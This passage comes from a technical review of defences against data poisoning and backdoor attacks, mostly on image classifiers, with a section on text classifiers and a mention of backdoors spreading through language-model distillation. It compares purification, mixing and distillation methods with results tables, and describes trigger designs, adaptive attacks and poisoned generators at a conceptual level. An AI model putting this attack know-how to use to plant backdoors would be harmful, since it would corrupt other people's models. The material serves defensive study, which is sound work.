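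In *PureGen*, Bhat, Jiang and colleagues (2024) measured the trade-off on CIFAR-10 with Narcissus, a clean-label backdoor attack whose trigger is a faint pattern spread over the whole image. The pattern changed pixels by up to 16 levels in 1% of the training images. In the group's main tests, the same poison succeeded 84% of the time without a defence.

| Noise steps | Clean accuracy | Attack success |
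|---|---|---|
| 75 | 91.0% | 7.1% |
| 100 | 90.6% | 5.6% |
| 125 | 89.8% | 4.4% |
| 150 | 89.6% | 4.2% |

These are averages over ten target classes that differ a lot, so the small changes at the bottom of the last column mean little, though the overall trend is clear enough.

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *ECLIPSE*, offer a mathematical reason why noise works. Let $p_t$ be the distribution of poisoned images after noising for a time $t$, and $q_t$ the distribution of clean images after the same treatment. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{KL}$ measures how far apart the two are, and it changes at the rate

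$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t\,\|\,q_t) = -\frac{g(t)^2}{2}\,D_F(p_t\,\|\,q_t)\;\le\;0,$$

where $g(t)$ is the strength of the noise and $D_F$, the Fisher divergence, is never negative. More noise therefore never makes poisoned images easier to tell from clean ones. But the same inequality holds for photographs of dogs and photographs of cats, so it describes the loss of content just as well. It gives no noise level at which the trigger has gone and the dog remains.

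Developers have to find that level by experiment. Bhat and colleagues compared each purified image with its poisoned version and with the clean original. After about 75 steps, the purified image was closer to the clean original. This measurement requires the clean originals, which a developer with a suspect dataset doesn't have, so the developer has to use a setting from someone who tested known poison.

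### DataElixir: finding, repairing and relabelling

Purification removes the square from a stamped image of a dog but leaves the false label "cat". *DataElixir* (Zhou, Lv and colleagues, 2023) also deals with the label and uses purification to find the poisoned images.

In DataElixir, the developer first trains a classifier on the suspect dataset without any defence. Each training image then goes through five rounds, each of which adds 150 steps of noise and then removes it. DataElixir keeps the last ten images from the denoising half of each round, which makes 50 versions of each training image, and the undefended classifier labels them all.

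The classifier should label all 50 versions of an ordinary dog image "dog". It labels versions of a stamped dog "cat" while the square remains and "dog" once the square is gone. DataElixir therefore counts how often the second most common label appears among the 50. If it appears at least five times, the image is suspicious. Otherwise, the image counts as benign if the most common label matches its given label, and as poisoned if it doesn't. Suppose the square survives the first round and vanishes in the second. The classifier then gives 10 votes for "cat" and 40 for "dog", so the image is suspicious. A genuine but blurry dog that gets 43 votes for "dog" and 7 for "deer" is also suspicious, which is a false alarm.

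The next step separates false alarms from poison by looking for the target class. The poisoned images all share one label but come from many classes, so their versions get a mix of new labels, such as dog, horse and frog. False alarms are fewer, and their new labels vary less. For each label, DataElixir measures how many versions come from flagged images and how mixed their new labels are, then looks for an outlier. On poisoned CIFAR-10, the target class had an average outlier score of 5.4, above the threshold of 2, while the highest score among the other classes averaged 1.0. On unpoisoned CIFAR-10, the highest score was 1.7, so the method correctly found no target class, but this score was closer to the threshold.

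DataElixir then changes only the flagged images that carry the target label. It returns all other images to the training set unchanged, including those flagged by mistake in other classes. Full replacement, by contrast, swaps every image for an imperfect copy.

To repair a picture of a dog stamped with a square, DataElixir ranks its 50 versions by their distance from the original, both in pixels and in the undefended classifier's internal features. It takes the version 80% of the way from the closest to the most distant, since a close match may still contain the square. If the versions received the same label, the picture gets that label. For suspicious images, the developer trains a new classifier on the images whose labels are already settled. If its prediction for an image matches the most common label among that image's 50 versions, the developer adds the image to the dataset with that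 label. The developer then trains the classifier a little further and uses it to label the remaining images.

Zhou and colleagues tested the whole procedure with 10% poison. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success, averaged over the attacks.

| Dataset | No defence | DataElixir |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, eight attacks | 93.09 / 97.36 | 93.35 / 1.51 |
| Tiny ImageNet, seven attacks | 64.82 / 97.55 | 65.73 / 0.79 |
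| Faces (LFW), four attacks | 94.16 / 96.68 | 94.23 / 0.37 |

The apparent rise in accuracy is relative to a model trained on poisoned data, whose false labels may have lowered that model's accuracy. Zhou and colleagues report no clean-data baseline, so the actual loss in accuracy is unknown. New models trained on the cleaned datasets performed similarly, so a developer can reuse the data. These models reached 93.05% clean accuracy and 1.13% attack success on CIFAR-10, and 65.75% and 0.41% on Tiny ImageNet.

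The relabelling is less accurate than it appears from these figures. After cleaning, 98.1% of the labels were right on CIFAR-10 and 95.0% on Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes. Missed poison and false alarms account for less than half a percentage point of the 5% of labels that were wrong on Tiny ImageNet, so the relabelling must have replaced one wrong label with another on nearly half of the poisoned images. That is still an improvement, because wrong labels scattered over many classes don't create a backdoor.

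A poison rate of 10% also makes the target class easy to find by counting labels. Each Tiny ImageNet class should hold 0.5% of the images, so adding another 10% makes the target class about twenty times too large. CIFAR-10 gives a fairer test at lower rates. With a simple corner patch on 1% to 10% of the images, attack success never exceeded 0.73%.

Detection was weakest on the only clean-label attack, with 92.8% of the poisoned images caught and 3.8% of clean ones flagged by mistake, though attack success still ended at 1.91%. The weaker detection makes sense because the method relies on label changes, and the poisoned images in this attack already had correct labels.

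Zhou and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack. Purified training images might retain a faint smudge where the square was, and the new model could learn to associate the smudge with "cat". An attacker who knew this would stamp a test image, purify it the same way and submit the result. For five attacks, this succeeded 3.1% to 4.5% of the time, compared with 0.6% to 1.3% for the plain triggers, so purification may leave a small residue. However, the test did not alter the poisoned training images, and other groups have since designed poison that DataElixir does not remove.

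### PureGen: purifying every image

Bhat and colleagues purify every training image once, without trying to identify the poisoned ones, then train in the ordinary way with the original labels. This suits clean-label attacks, where the labels are correct, but if an attacker had stamped a trigger on a picture of a dog and labelled it "cat", the wrong label would remain.

One of the two kinds of generator is a diffusion model trained on only the first 250 of the usual 1,000 noise steps. It can't generate realistic images from scratch, because all its capacity goes into making small repairs to existing images. With 75 steps of purification, it gave 91.0% clean accuracy and 7.1% attack success, compared with 90.1% and 9.1% for a model trained on all 1,000 steps.

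The other is an energy-based model, a network that gives each image a single number, its energy, which is low for natural-looking images and higher for odd ones. Poisoned images tend to score high. Purification moves the image downhill in small steps:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k - \eta\,\nabla G(x_k) + \sqrt{2\eta}\;\epsilon_k .$$

$G$ is the energy, $\eta$ the step size and $\epsilon_k$ fresh random noise. The gradient term makes the image look more natural, and the noise disrupts the attacker's carefully tuned pattern. Bhat and colleagues stop after about 150 steps in their main tests. If the process ran much longer, images of dogs would eventually drift into other classes.

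Purifying CIFAR-10 took 923 seconds with the energy-based model and 4,181 seconds with the diffusion model. Training one classifier took another 3,690 seconds. A developer who trains several models on the purified data only has to purify it once.

### PureVQ-GAN and the JPEG comparison

Branch, Pooladzandi and colleagues (2025), in *PureVQ-GAN*, replace the many small steps with one pass through a bottleneck. An encoder turns a CIFAR-10 image into an 8-by-8 grid of vectors. The system replaces each vector with the nearest of 512 entries in a learned codebook, and a decoder rebuilds the picture from those entries:

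$$e_q = \arg\min_{e_k}\ \lVert z_e(x) - e_k\rVert_2 .$$

In this formula, $z_e(x)$ is the encoder's vector at one position and $e_1,\dots,e_{512}$ are the codebook entries. Choosing among 512 entries takes 9 bits, so 64 positions hold 576 bits, compared with 24,576 for the uncompressed image. Those 576 bits can encode a scene such as a dog on a lawn, but they leave little room for an arbitrary faint pattern.

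The bottleneck provides most of the protection. A codebook of only 64 entries still brought attack success close to zero. The decoder alone would produce blurry images, so Branch and colleagues train a second network, the discriminator, to tell reconstructions from real images, which forces the decoder to make them sharper. Without the discriminator, the defence stayed strong but accuracy fell. The group reports that its method runs over 50 times as fast as defences that take many steps.

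One of their figures is hard to reconcile with the rest. They report a signal-to-noise ratio above 40 decibels for the purified images, which corresponds to a typical error of at most 2.6 brightness levels. If they measured this against the poisoned input, the change would be too small to erase a perturbation of 8 levels. If they measured it against the clean original, the result would be remarkable for 576 bits.

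The comparison covers Narcissus and two attacks without a trigger, all of which change images by a few brightness levels. Gradient Matching alters images so that training on them has the same effect on the classifier as learning a false label for one chosen picture. Bullseye Polytope surrounds the chosen picture with poisoned images in the network's internal representation, and is used here against fine-tuning. Among the older defences, EPIc discards images that look isolated during training, and FrieNDs adds noise tuned to keep the classifier's predictions unchanged. JPEG is ordinary image compression. Each cell gives clean accuracy and attack success in per cent.

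| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Gradient Matching | Narcissus | Bullseye Polytope |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8 / 44.0 | 94.9 / 44.0 | 89.8 / 46.0 |
| EPIc | 85.1 / 10.0 | 82.2 / 27.3 | 82.0 / 42.0 |
| FrieNDs | 91.2 / 0.0 | 91.0 / 8.3 | 87.8 / 8.0 |
| JPEG | 90.0 / 0.0 | 92.9 / 1.8 | 90.4 / 0.0 |
| PureGen, diffusion | 90.9 / 0.0 | 91.0 / 1.6 | 91.5 / 0.0 |
| PureGen, energy-based | 93.0 / 1.0 | 92.9 / 1.4 | 87.5 / 0.0 |
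| PureVQ-GAN | 92.8 / 0.0 | 94.6 / 1.6 | 91.4 / 0.0 |

All rows but the last match figures that Bhat and colleagues published a year earlier, so only the PureVQ-GAN results are new. The Gradient Matching success rates come from 100 attempts, so the 1.0% for the energy-based model is a single success.

JPEG compression stops both triggerless attacks completely and leaves Narcissus at 1.8%, within a fraction of a percentage point of the generative models. It works on the same principle, discarding fine detail that people hardly notice, which makes up most of a faint perturbation. It needs no generator, no training images and almost no computing time. Bhat and colleagues call it "a strong baseline" in their conference slides.

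In these three tests, the best generative models beat JPEG by one to three points in clean accuracy, but in each test at least one other has a smaller gain or does worse than JPEG. The gap between generative models and JPEG is wider in harder tests.

| Harder test | None | JPEG | PureGen, diffusion | PureGen, energy-based |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narcissus on CINIC-10 | 86.3 / 62.1 | 81.1 / 18.9 | 79.4 / 4.8 | 82.4 / 7.7 |
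| Gradient Matching on Tiny ImageNet | 65.2 / 26.0 | 60.0 / 10.0 | 50.5 / 0.0 | 63.3 / 2.0 |
| Bullseye Polytope on CIFAR-100 | 70.1 / 98.0 | 50.4 / 8.0 | 54.5 / 9.0 | 65.0 / 6.0 |
| Narcissus on CIFAR-10, 10% poison | 84.6 / 96.3 | 84.7 / 17.0 | 85.9 / 6.4 | 86.1 / 52.5 |

CINIC-10 is a larger collection of small images in the same ten classes as CIFAR-10. With JPEG, attacks on CINIC-10 succeeded 18.9% of the time on average, but 92% of the time for one target class. The highest success rate for any target class was 7.7% with the diffusion model and 29.5% with the energy-based model.

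Neither generator is better in every case. The diffusion model removes more poison, but it lowered accuracy on Tiny ImageNet by almost 15 points. The energy-based model preserves accuracy with 100 or 200 classes, but the attack still succeeded on about half the triggered images when 10% of CIFAR-10 was poisoned (every image in the target class). When the attacker also doubled the strength of the pattern to 16 levels, the attack succeeded 69% of the time with the diffusion model and 78% with the energy-based model. Alternating between the two for several rounds only reduced this to 54%.

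### Cleaning test inputs as well

PureVQ-GAN has an advantage that the table doesn't show, because it also purifies test images before they are classified and PureGen doesn't. This step may erase the Narcissus pattern from a test image. An attack success rate of 1.6% could then mean that the classifier has no backdoor, or that it has one but the purifier removed the trigger. A developer who deployed the classifier without the purifier would need to know which, but Branch and colleagues don't report testing the classifier on unpurified images.

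*SemPurify* (Yu, Meerza and colleagues, 2026) cleans images as they reach an already poisoned classifier, and changes neither the classifier nor its training data. It blurs each incoming image to break up the trigger, then restores it with a public text-to-image model. A separate image-tagging model guides the restoration with a list of tags, such as "church" and "sky", and a numerical summary of the picture. On CIFAR-10, this lowered average attack success from 99.9% to 1.2% and clean accuracy from 89.4% to 86.3%. The classifier gave the correct label for 85.0% of the purified triggered images.

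The same technique might work on training images, but Yu and colleagues did not try it. They compared it with DataElixir, also run only on inputs, and attack success with DataElixir averaged 1.3% on CIFAR-10 and 34.4% on Imagenette. These results are little evidence of how well DataElixir cleans datasets, because they leave out the retraining. On images 256 pixels wide, DataElixir took 15.3 seconds per image and SemPurify took 0.5. At its speed, DataElixir would need almost six months to process a million images on one processor.

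### Poison that lowers accuracy overall

Some attackers try to make a whole dataset useless for training by adding a faint pattern to every image while leaving the labels correct. The classifier learns the patterns as a shortcut and fails on ordinary photographs, which don't have them. These attacks have no target class, so their effect is measured by the classifier's accuracy on clean images.

Wang and colleagues built ECLIPSE for this case. Against nine such attacks on CIFAR-10, a classifier's average accuracy was 27.2% with no defence, 79.5% with JPEG compression and 83.7% with ECLIPSE. Wang and colleagues also report how much accuracy the defences lose when there is no poison, which many others omit. ECLIPSE lowered accuracy from 94.95% to 90.43%, and JPEG lowered it to 85.23%. (Bhat and colleagues lost less with JPEG, probably because they compressed less.) On ImageNet, the two defences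 were almost level, at 62.1% for ECLIPSE and 61.9% for JPEG, averaged over three attacks and clean data.

Noise removes some poison patterns sooner than others. A pattern that varies from pixel to pixel disappears quickly, while a smooth tint lasts much longer. For one poison that was hard to remove, accuracy was 55% after 50 steps of noise and 83% after 100. For one that was easy to remove, accuracy was already 88% after 50 steps and fell to 84% by 150, because the extra noise only damaged the images. ECLIPSE uses 100 steps and adds two treatments that take little compute. It converts 40% of the images to greyscale, which removes smooth tints, and adds a little noise to all of them.

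The grey images and light noise matter more than the diffusion model. Diffusion alone gave an average accuracy of 60.2% over eight attacks, while the grey images and noise alone gave 70.5%. All three together gave 83.8%. Against one attack that barely works, however, ECLIPSE did harm, lowering accuracy from 86.6% with no defence to 77.2%.

In an adaptive test, Wang and colleagues crafted poison using knowledge of both the diffusion network and the extra treatments. Accuracy with ECLIPSE was 82.6%, close to its average. They concede that the method is weaker against attacks that blur or warp whole images, where the change to each pixel has no fixed limit.

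### Where the generator learned what clean images look like

All four groups set out to clean CIFAR-10, but they trained their generators on very different images.

| Defence | Source of the generator's training images |
|---|---|
| DataElixir | CIFAR-10 itself, without poison |
| PureGen | 70,000 ImageNet pictures in the same ten classes |
| ECLIPSE | About 2,000 clean images like those in CIFAR-10, each copied several times |
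| PureVQ-GAN | The poisoned CIFAR-10 training set |

DataElixir's main result therefore benefits from a large advantage that no developer with a suspect dataset would have. Its generator was trained on the clean original of every image the attacker altered. Bhat and colleagues ran the same set-up for reference and labelled it a "cheating" baseline. DataElixir's Tiny ImageNet test has a similar problem, because its generator was trained on the full ImageNet collection, which includes Tiny ImageNet.

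The defence also works with generators trained on other datasets. Zhou and colleagues repeated five of the CIFAR-10 attacks with other generators. Average clean accuracy was 93.4% with the CIFAR-10 generator, 92.7% with one trained on ImageNet and 90.2% with one trained only on celebrity faces. Average attack success stayed below 1% with all three. The face generator restores images of frogs and lorries poorly, and it raised more false alarms, but its training data didn't contain the trigger either. Bhat and colleagues also found that the defence held with generators trained on flowers or faces, although accuracy fell slightly with the energy-based model and more with the diffusion model.

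ECLIPSE, by contrast, needs a small set of trusted images from the same source as the suspect data. Average accuracy was 81.9% with about 1,000 trusted images and 83.8% with 2,000. It fell to 80.8% with 4,000, mostly because of one attack, so more clean data isn't automatically better here. Bhat and colleagues' generators needed no trusted CIFAR-10 images to restore accuracy to between 83% and 85% after one attack of this kind had reduced it to 11.5%.

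Cleaning can fail when the generator's own training data contains the poison. Zhou and colleagues trained a diffusion model on CIFAR-10 images with a patch in the corner, then used it to clean a dataset with the same patch. The attack still succeeded 99.76% of the time. The generator had learned that pictures often have a patch in that corner, so it restored the patch with the rest of the image. DataElixir still relabelled 85% of the poisoned images. If the usual 10% of the dataset was poisoned, the remaining 15% came to about 700 images, which was evidently enough for a backdoor.

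The same generator removed four other triggers, leaving attack success between 0.7% and 1.5%. It also didn't plant the patch in those datasets, where the patch triggered the target class less than 1% of the time. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a developer with no trustworthy source could train a generator on data from several untrustworthy ones, as long as those sources don't share a trigger with the suspect dataset. But a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't check whether they share it.

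PureVQ-GAN seems to contradict the 99.76% result, but it was tested on a very different poison. Its generator learned from the same dataset it was meant to clean, and attack success still ended between 0% and 1.6%. Branch and colleagues altered 1% of the images, by at most 8 brightness levels. The corner patch is opaque, looks the same every time and, at Zhou and colleagues' usual rate, appears in one image out of ten. A mark that strong remains visible under 150 steps of noise, and it is common enough for a generator to learn as an ordinary part of the picture. A codebook of 512 entries could easily include one for a corner with a white square. Branch and colleagues did not test such a trigger, so their result supports training the generator on the suspect dataset only when the poison is rare and faint.

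Faintness may be the more important of the two properties. Bhat and colleagues poisoned every class of their generators' training data with Narcissus patterns. At 8 levels, attack success stayed below 2% with both generators. At 16 levels, where the pattern starts to become visible, attack success rose from 8.7% to 17.7% with the energy-based model, and to 44% for the worst class. With the diffusion model it stayed at 2.9%, but clean accuracy fell from 90.3% to 83.7%.

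Starting from a public generator may also help. In *DEFUSE*, Chen, Gui and colleagues (2026) built a detector for backdoored inputs. As part of this work, they fine-tuned a pretrained diffusion model on data with up to about 3.3% poison, and the poison had no significant effect. They suggest that the model's earlier training already limits what it generates. If so, the protection comes from the outside images used in that training.

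## Experiments with image mixing and distillation, and the clean data they need

A developer who doesn't trust any generator can still alter suspect images by combining them with each other. Mixup and CutMix are two standard ways to do this, and each takes only a few lines of code. Developers normally use them to make classifiers more accurate. Each time an image comes up in training, the software combines it with a second, random image and combines their labels in the same proportion.

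### How mixing weakens a trigger

Mixup averages the two images pixel by pixel:

$$\tilde x = \lambda x_1 + (1-\lambda)\,x_2, \qquad \tilde y = \lambda y_1 + (1-\lambda)\,y_2,$$

where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the images, $y_1$ and $y_2$ their labels, and $\lambda$ a random number between 0 and 1. Suppose $x_1$ is the stamped dog with the label "cat", $x_2$ is an ordinary horse, and $\lambda$ is 0.6. A pixel inside the white square has a brightness of 255, and the same pixel in the horse picture has a brightness of 55. The mixed pixel gets $0.6\times255+0.4\times55=175$, and the mixed label is 60% "cat" and 40% "horse".

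CutMix pastes a rectangle from the second image over the first. The rectangle's sides are $\sqrt{1-\lambda}$ times those of the image, so with $\lambda=0.75$ on a 32-by-32-pixel image, it measures 16 by 16 pixels and covers a quarter of the image. The label becomes 75% "cat" and 25% "horse". If the rectangle covers the white square, the square disappears but the label is still mostly "cat".

In ordinary training, the square always comes with a full "cat" label. Mixup fades the square and the label together, so a square at 60% strength comes with a 60% "cat" label. A network can learn this proportion and then still classify a test image with a full-strength square as "cat". CutMix breaks the proportion because a square that survives keeps its full brightness, while its label is on average only about half to two-thirds "cat" when the other image comes from a different class. Other CutMix images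 have part of the "cat" label but no square.

### The 2020 experiment

Borgnia, Cherepanova and colleagues tested both techniques on CIFAR-10 in *Strong Data Augmentation Sanitizes Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks Without an Accuracy Tradeoff* (2020). They put a 4-by-4-pixel patch on training images from the target class, so every label was correct. To measure attack success, they put the patch on test images from another class and counted how often the classifier chose the target class. Each cell gives clean accuracy and then attack success in per cent, averaged over four runs.

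| Training | Patch on every target-class image | Patch on a tenth of them |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85 / 100 | 94 / 57 |
| Mixup | 85 / 100 | 95 / 42 |
| CutMix | 94 / 36 | 95 / 23 |

When every training image of a class has the patch, the network can recognise the class by the patch alone and then fails on images of that class without the patch. Each class makes up a tenth of the test set, so failing on nearly all of one class would explain the drop from 94% to 85%. CutMix hides the patch often enough that the network has to learn what the class looks like.

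Borgnia and colleagues suggest that CutMix does better than mixup because it can cut the patch apart. How often that happens depends on where the patch is. The rectangle covers a pixel at the centre of the image in half of all mixes under their placement rule, but a pixel in the extreme corner in only one out of eight. For a corner trigger, the mismatch between square and label is probably the larger effect. Either way, the attack still works 23% or 36% of the time.

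The group also tested Gradient Matching, the triggerless attack that makes a classifier mislabel one chosen image. The attacker changed 1% of the training images by up to 16 brightness levels. In the adaptive version, the attacker made the poisoned images using a network trained with the same defence.

The comparison included three other defences. Cutout blanks out a random part of each image. MaxUp makes several altered versions of an image, here four cutouts, and trains on whichever the network handles worst. Differentially private training limits the influence of each image on every training step and adds random noise. (Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one training record can change an algorithm's output.)

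| Training | Clean accuracy | Attack success | Adaptive attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 92.1% | 90% | 90% |
| Mixup of two images | 91.5% | 45% | 72% |
| Mixup of four images | 87.5% | 5% | 55% |
| CutMix | 91.6% | 75% | 60% |
| Cutout | 91.6% | 60% | 81% |
| MaxUp with cutout | 86.1% | 5% | 20% |
| Differentially private, less noise | 91.3% | 77% | 86% |
| Differentially private, more noise | 81.6% | 1% | 40% |

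Mixup defends better than CutMix against the ordinary attack here. Borgnia and colleagues think this is because mixup forces predictions to change gradually from one image to the next, which makes it hard for an attacker to change the prediction for just one photograph, such as Rex's.

The title's claim of no accuracy tradeoff holds for two-image mixup, CutMix and cutout, which lower accuracy by at most 0.6 points, but attacks still succeed 45% to 75% of the time. The two augmentations that reduce attack success to 5% lower accuracy by 4.6 and 6 points. That is still a smaller loss than with differentially private training, which lowers accuracy by 10.5 points to reduce attack success to 1%. MaxUp is also the most effective against an attacker who knows the defence.

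CutMix is the only defence that does better against the adaptive attack. Borgnia and colleagues explain that the attacker can't predict where the rectangle will fall. With 20 runs per setting, however, the difference between 75% and 60% is three runs. (Twenty runs with one picture each can only give multiples of five, and several of the published rates are not, so the counting must have been more complicated than the paper describes.)

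### Distillation with clean, labelled images

Mixing leaves the suspect labels in place, but distillation can replace them with a teacher's predictions. The teacher can itself be poisoned, as long as the images don't activate its backdoor, but finding such images is difficult.

Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, assume that the developer has a poisoned model and a small set of clean images with correct labels. The developer trains a copy of the model a little further on the clean images, and this copy becomes the teacher. The original poisoned model is the student. It trains on the same images and labels while also matching the teacher's attention maps, which are

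$$A(F)=\sum_i |F_i|^2 ,$$

where $F_i$ is the activation of channel $i$ at each position in the image. The map shows where the network responds most strongly. In a poisoned model, the response to a stamped dog is concentrated on the square.

Matching maps on clean images can change the response to a square that none of those images contain. Li and colleagues reason that the sum includes the backdoor's channels even when clean images barely activate them, so training adjusts those channels too. In their test with a corner patch, attack success was 98.4% after matching the channels one by one and 3.8% after matching the summed maps.

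With 5% of the training set as clean data, distillation lowered average attack success over six attacks from 99.0% to 7.2%, and clean accuracy from 83.5% to 80.8%. Further training on the clean images without distillation left attack success at 37.4%. With only 1% clean data, attack success after distillation was 35.9%, and with 20% it was almost zero. Li and colleagues also set the weight of the attention term separately for each attack, which a developer facing an unknown attack can't do. They suggest raising the weight until clean accuracy falls too far, but measuring clean accuracy also requires clean labelled images.

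Later groups had mixed results with the method. In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) report that the method leaves a "non-negligible" attack success rate and lowers accuracy. Another group measured an average of 11.3% on CIFAR-10 and 31.8% on a set of traffic signs.

### Distillation with clean, unlabelled images

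*Backdoor Cleansing with Unlabeled Data* (Pang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) uses no labels. Its student model starts as a copy of the poisoned model with some of the weights replaced by random numbers, from 1% in the earliest layers to 27% in the deeper ones. The student then learns only to match the poisoned model's output probabilities on clean images.

Using 2,500 unlabelled images, they reduced average attack success on CIFAR-10 from 97.2% to 3.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.6%. On the traffic signs, attack success was 0.5% after the defence. They gave six other defences the same images with correct labels. Two of those defences reached lower attack success on CIFAR-10, but both lost more accuracy.

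The images can be unlabeled but must be free of the trigger, so the developer can't just reuse the suspect dataset with its labels removed. *On-policy distillation as a Backdoor Propagation Channel* (2026) reports an experiment with language models in which the student's internal response to the trigger kept growing during distillation when 2% of the training inputs contained the trigger.

Pang and colleagues also tried to clean their CIFAR-10 models with images from other datasets. With 2,500 images from Tiny ImageNet, attack success averaged 15.3%, but an attack that blends in a noise pattern still succeeded 61.8% of the time. With traffic sign images, an attack that warps images still succeeded 83.9% of the time, and average clean accuracy fell to 82.6%. A more varied set of 20,000 ImageNet images worked better, with 9.7% attack success and 92.0% accuracy.

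Adding more outside images raised the success rate of three of the attacks. Pang and colleagues suspect that some pictures from the web contain light noise resembling the triggers. This would fit the earlier evidence that students inherit a teacher's backdoor when their images happen to activate it. An attacker can exploit this by choosing a trigger that occurs naturally in clean images, as in *Clean Data Can Still Carry Backdoors*.

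Distillation with clean images and a clean teacher may still not fully remove a backdoor. *Hidden Backdoor Attack on Deep Contrastive Clustering* (2026) tests this defense on a poisoned model that sorts images into groups without labels. The teacher was trained without poison, and the distillation used a hand-screened tenth of the dataset. The share of triggered images placed in the right group rose from 73.3% to 85.8%, so the defense weakened the backdoor but did not remove it.

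### Finding poison with a few clean texts

For text classifiers, *BeDKD* (Wu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses clean examples to find some of the poison and then trains against it. It deliberately mislabels 320 clean texts per class and trains a copy of the poisoned model on them, with an extra loss term that keeps the copy otherwise close to the original. The copy unlearns the normal link between meaning and label but tends to keep the link between trigger and target class.

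The two models therefore give different probabilities for ordinary text and similar ones for poisoned text. For an ordinary film review, the original might give "positive" a probability of 0.95 and the copy 0.10, a difference of 0.85. For a review with the trigger, they might give 0.99 and 0.97, a difference of 0.02. Wu and colleagues treat a text as poisoned if the average difference over all classes is below 0.1. This misses about half of the poisoned texts in one attack, but the next stage needs only 32 of them. It wrongly flags at most 2.1% of clean texts.

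In that stage, the student alternates between two tasks. On the clean texts, it learns to match the poisoned teacher and the correct labels, and on the 32 poisoned texts, it learns to move away from both the teacher and the false label. Wu and colleagues tested this against six attacks on each of three datasets. They also trained models on unpoisoned data, which provides a baseline.

| Dataset | Clean-data baseline | Clean accuracy with BeDKD | Attack success, before and after |
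|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST2) | 92.0% | 90.6% | 96.0% → 1.8% |
| Offensive language (OLID) | 82.8% | 82.0% | 97.8% → 1.3% |
| News topics (AGnews) | 94.0% | 93.5% | 99.2% → 0.8% |

Ordinary distillation on the clean film reviews left attack success at about 93%, which seems to contradict Pang and colleagues. The difference probably comes from how the student is initialised. If it begins as a copy of the poisoned model, it already agrees with the teacher on clean text, so distillation doesn't remove the backdoor. Pang and colleagues randomise some of the weights first, and the Darmstadt student starts from scratch.

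Wu and colleagues also replaced the clean texts from the offensive-language dataset with texts written by GPT-4o, a commercial language model. The attack success rate ended at 1.5%, but clean accuracy fell from 82.1% to 79.4%. This approach requires the developer to trust an outside model instead of a collection of clean texts.

### Using only the suspect dataset

Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Victim and The Beneficiary*, use no clean data and no outside model. They rely on the assumption that a network learns a repeated trigger faster than it learns what dogs and cats look like. Early in training, it is therefore confident about poisoned images and unsure about the rest. They measure this with the entropy of its predictions,

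$$e=-\sum_k p_k\log p_k ,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability given to class $k$. With three classes, a confident prediction of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 has an entropy of 0.11, and an unsure one of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 has an entropy of 1.09.

The first network, the Victim, trains on the whole dataset for one pass, then only on low-entropy images. It becomes good at recognising the trigger but bad at almost everything else. The second network, the Beneficiary, which the developer wants to keep, trains on the remaining images with a form of mixing called AttentionMix. This blends the region where the network responds most strongly with the same region of another image. In a poisoned image, that region is usually the trigger.

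Halfway through its training, the Beneficiary also gets the suspicious images, without their original labels. It assigns each one a new label, and the method then subtracts the Victim's prediction from that label. Suppose the backdoor still affects the Beneficiary slightly, and it labels the stamped dog "cat". If the Victim gives "cat" a probability of 0.98, only 0.02 of the label remains, and the image has almost no effect on training. If the Beneficiary correctly labels the image "dog", and the Victim gives "dog" a probability of 0.01, then 0.99 remains.

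On CIFAR-10 with 10% poison, none of seven attacks succeeded more than 1.2% of the time. Clean accuracy stayed between 93.9% and 94.4%, within about a point of ordinary training on the same poisoned data. In the same comparison, Neural Attention Distillation, which used clean images, limited attack success to between 1.0% and 3.5%, but its accuracy was only 87.7% to 91.0%.

Replacing AttentionMix with Mixup or CutMix made the defence much less effective when the poison was hard to filter out. An attack that generates a different trigger for each image succeeded 42% of the time with Mixup and 53% with CutMix, compared with 1.1% with AttentionMix. *Filter, Obstruct and Dilute* (2025) added mixing mainly to recover clean accuracy, after blurring the images and learning cautiously from uncertain labels had already cut attack success from 90% to 1%.

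Zhu and colleagues tested poison rates from 10% to 50% but none lower, and a rarer trigger gives the Victim less to learn from. The assumption that networks learn poisoned images faster can also fail. Binyan Xu and colleagues, whose CLIP-guided defence was described earlier, tested an older method that looks for images whose training loss falls unusually fast. Two attacks that change only the labels still succeeded against it 99.6% and 100% of the time. Zhu and colleagues didn't try such attacks. The assumption remains popular, though. For example, *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) attaches a decoy branch to absorb whatever the network learns most easily, and discards the branch after training.

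### Trusted data or a filtered subset

Defences that need clean data could instead use the part of the suspect dataset that looks clean. Binyan Xu and colleagues tried this with four defences that repair a poisoned model. They first dropped images whose labels were implausible according to CLIP and images that were suspiciously easy for the poisoned model, which left about 70% of the data. Each cell below gives clean accuracy and then attack success in per cent, averaged over four kinds of attack on CIFAR-10.

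| Defence | How it repairs the model | 5% trusted data | Filtered subset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-Pruning | Removes neurons that clean images don't activate | 92.4 / 32.1 | 93.3 / 29.1 |
| Mode Connectivity Repair | Searches for a cleaner model on a path between two others | 87.9 / 55.0 | 90.2 / 8.1 |
| Adversarial Neuron Pruning | Removes neurons that are unusually sensitive | 86.0 / 11.9 | 86.4 / 7.3 |
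| I-BAU | Trains against the input changes that most disturb the model | 88.7 / 17.3 | 90.9 / 23.3 |

Three of the four defences did better with the filtered subset, and Mode Connectivity Repair did far better. But the subset was about 14 times as large as the trusted set, and Binyan Xu and colleagues credit the extra data for the improvement. They didn't test a trusted set of the same size, which might have done better still.

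I-BAU got worse, mostly against attacks that change only labels, whose success rate rose from 6.6% to 43.4%. The paper doesn't explain why. Some false labels may have passed the filter, and I-BAU may be sensitive to them. A developer without trusted data couldn't tell in advance which defences will work. The filter also depends on CLIP, so the developer has to trust that model instead of a set of clean images.

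### When inferred labels are wrong

The methods get their labels from different places, and this determines which mistakes can hurt them.

| Defence | Trusted data | Source of the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup and CutMix | None | The suspect dataset |
| Neural Attention Distillation | 5% of the training set | People who labelled it correctly |
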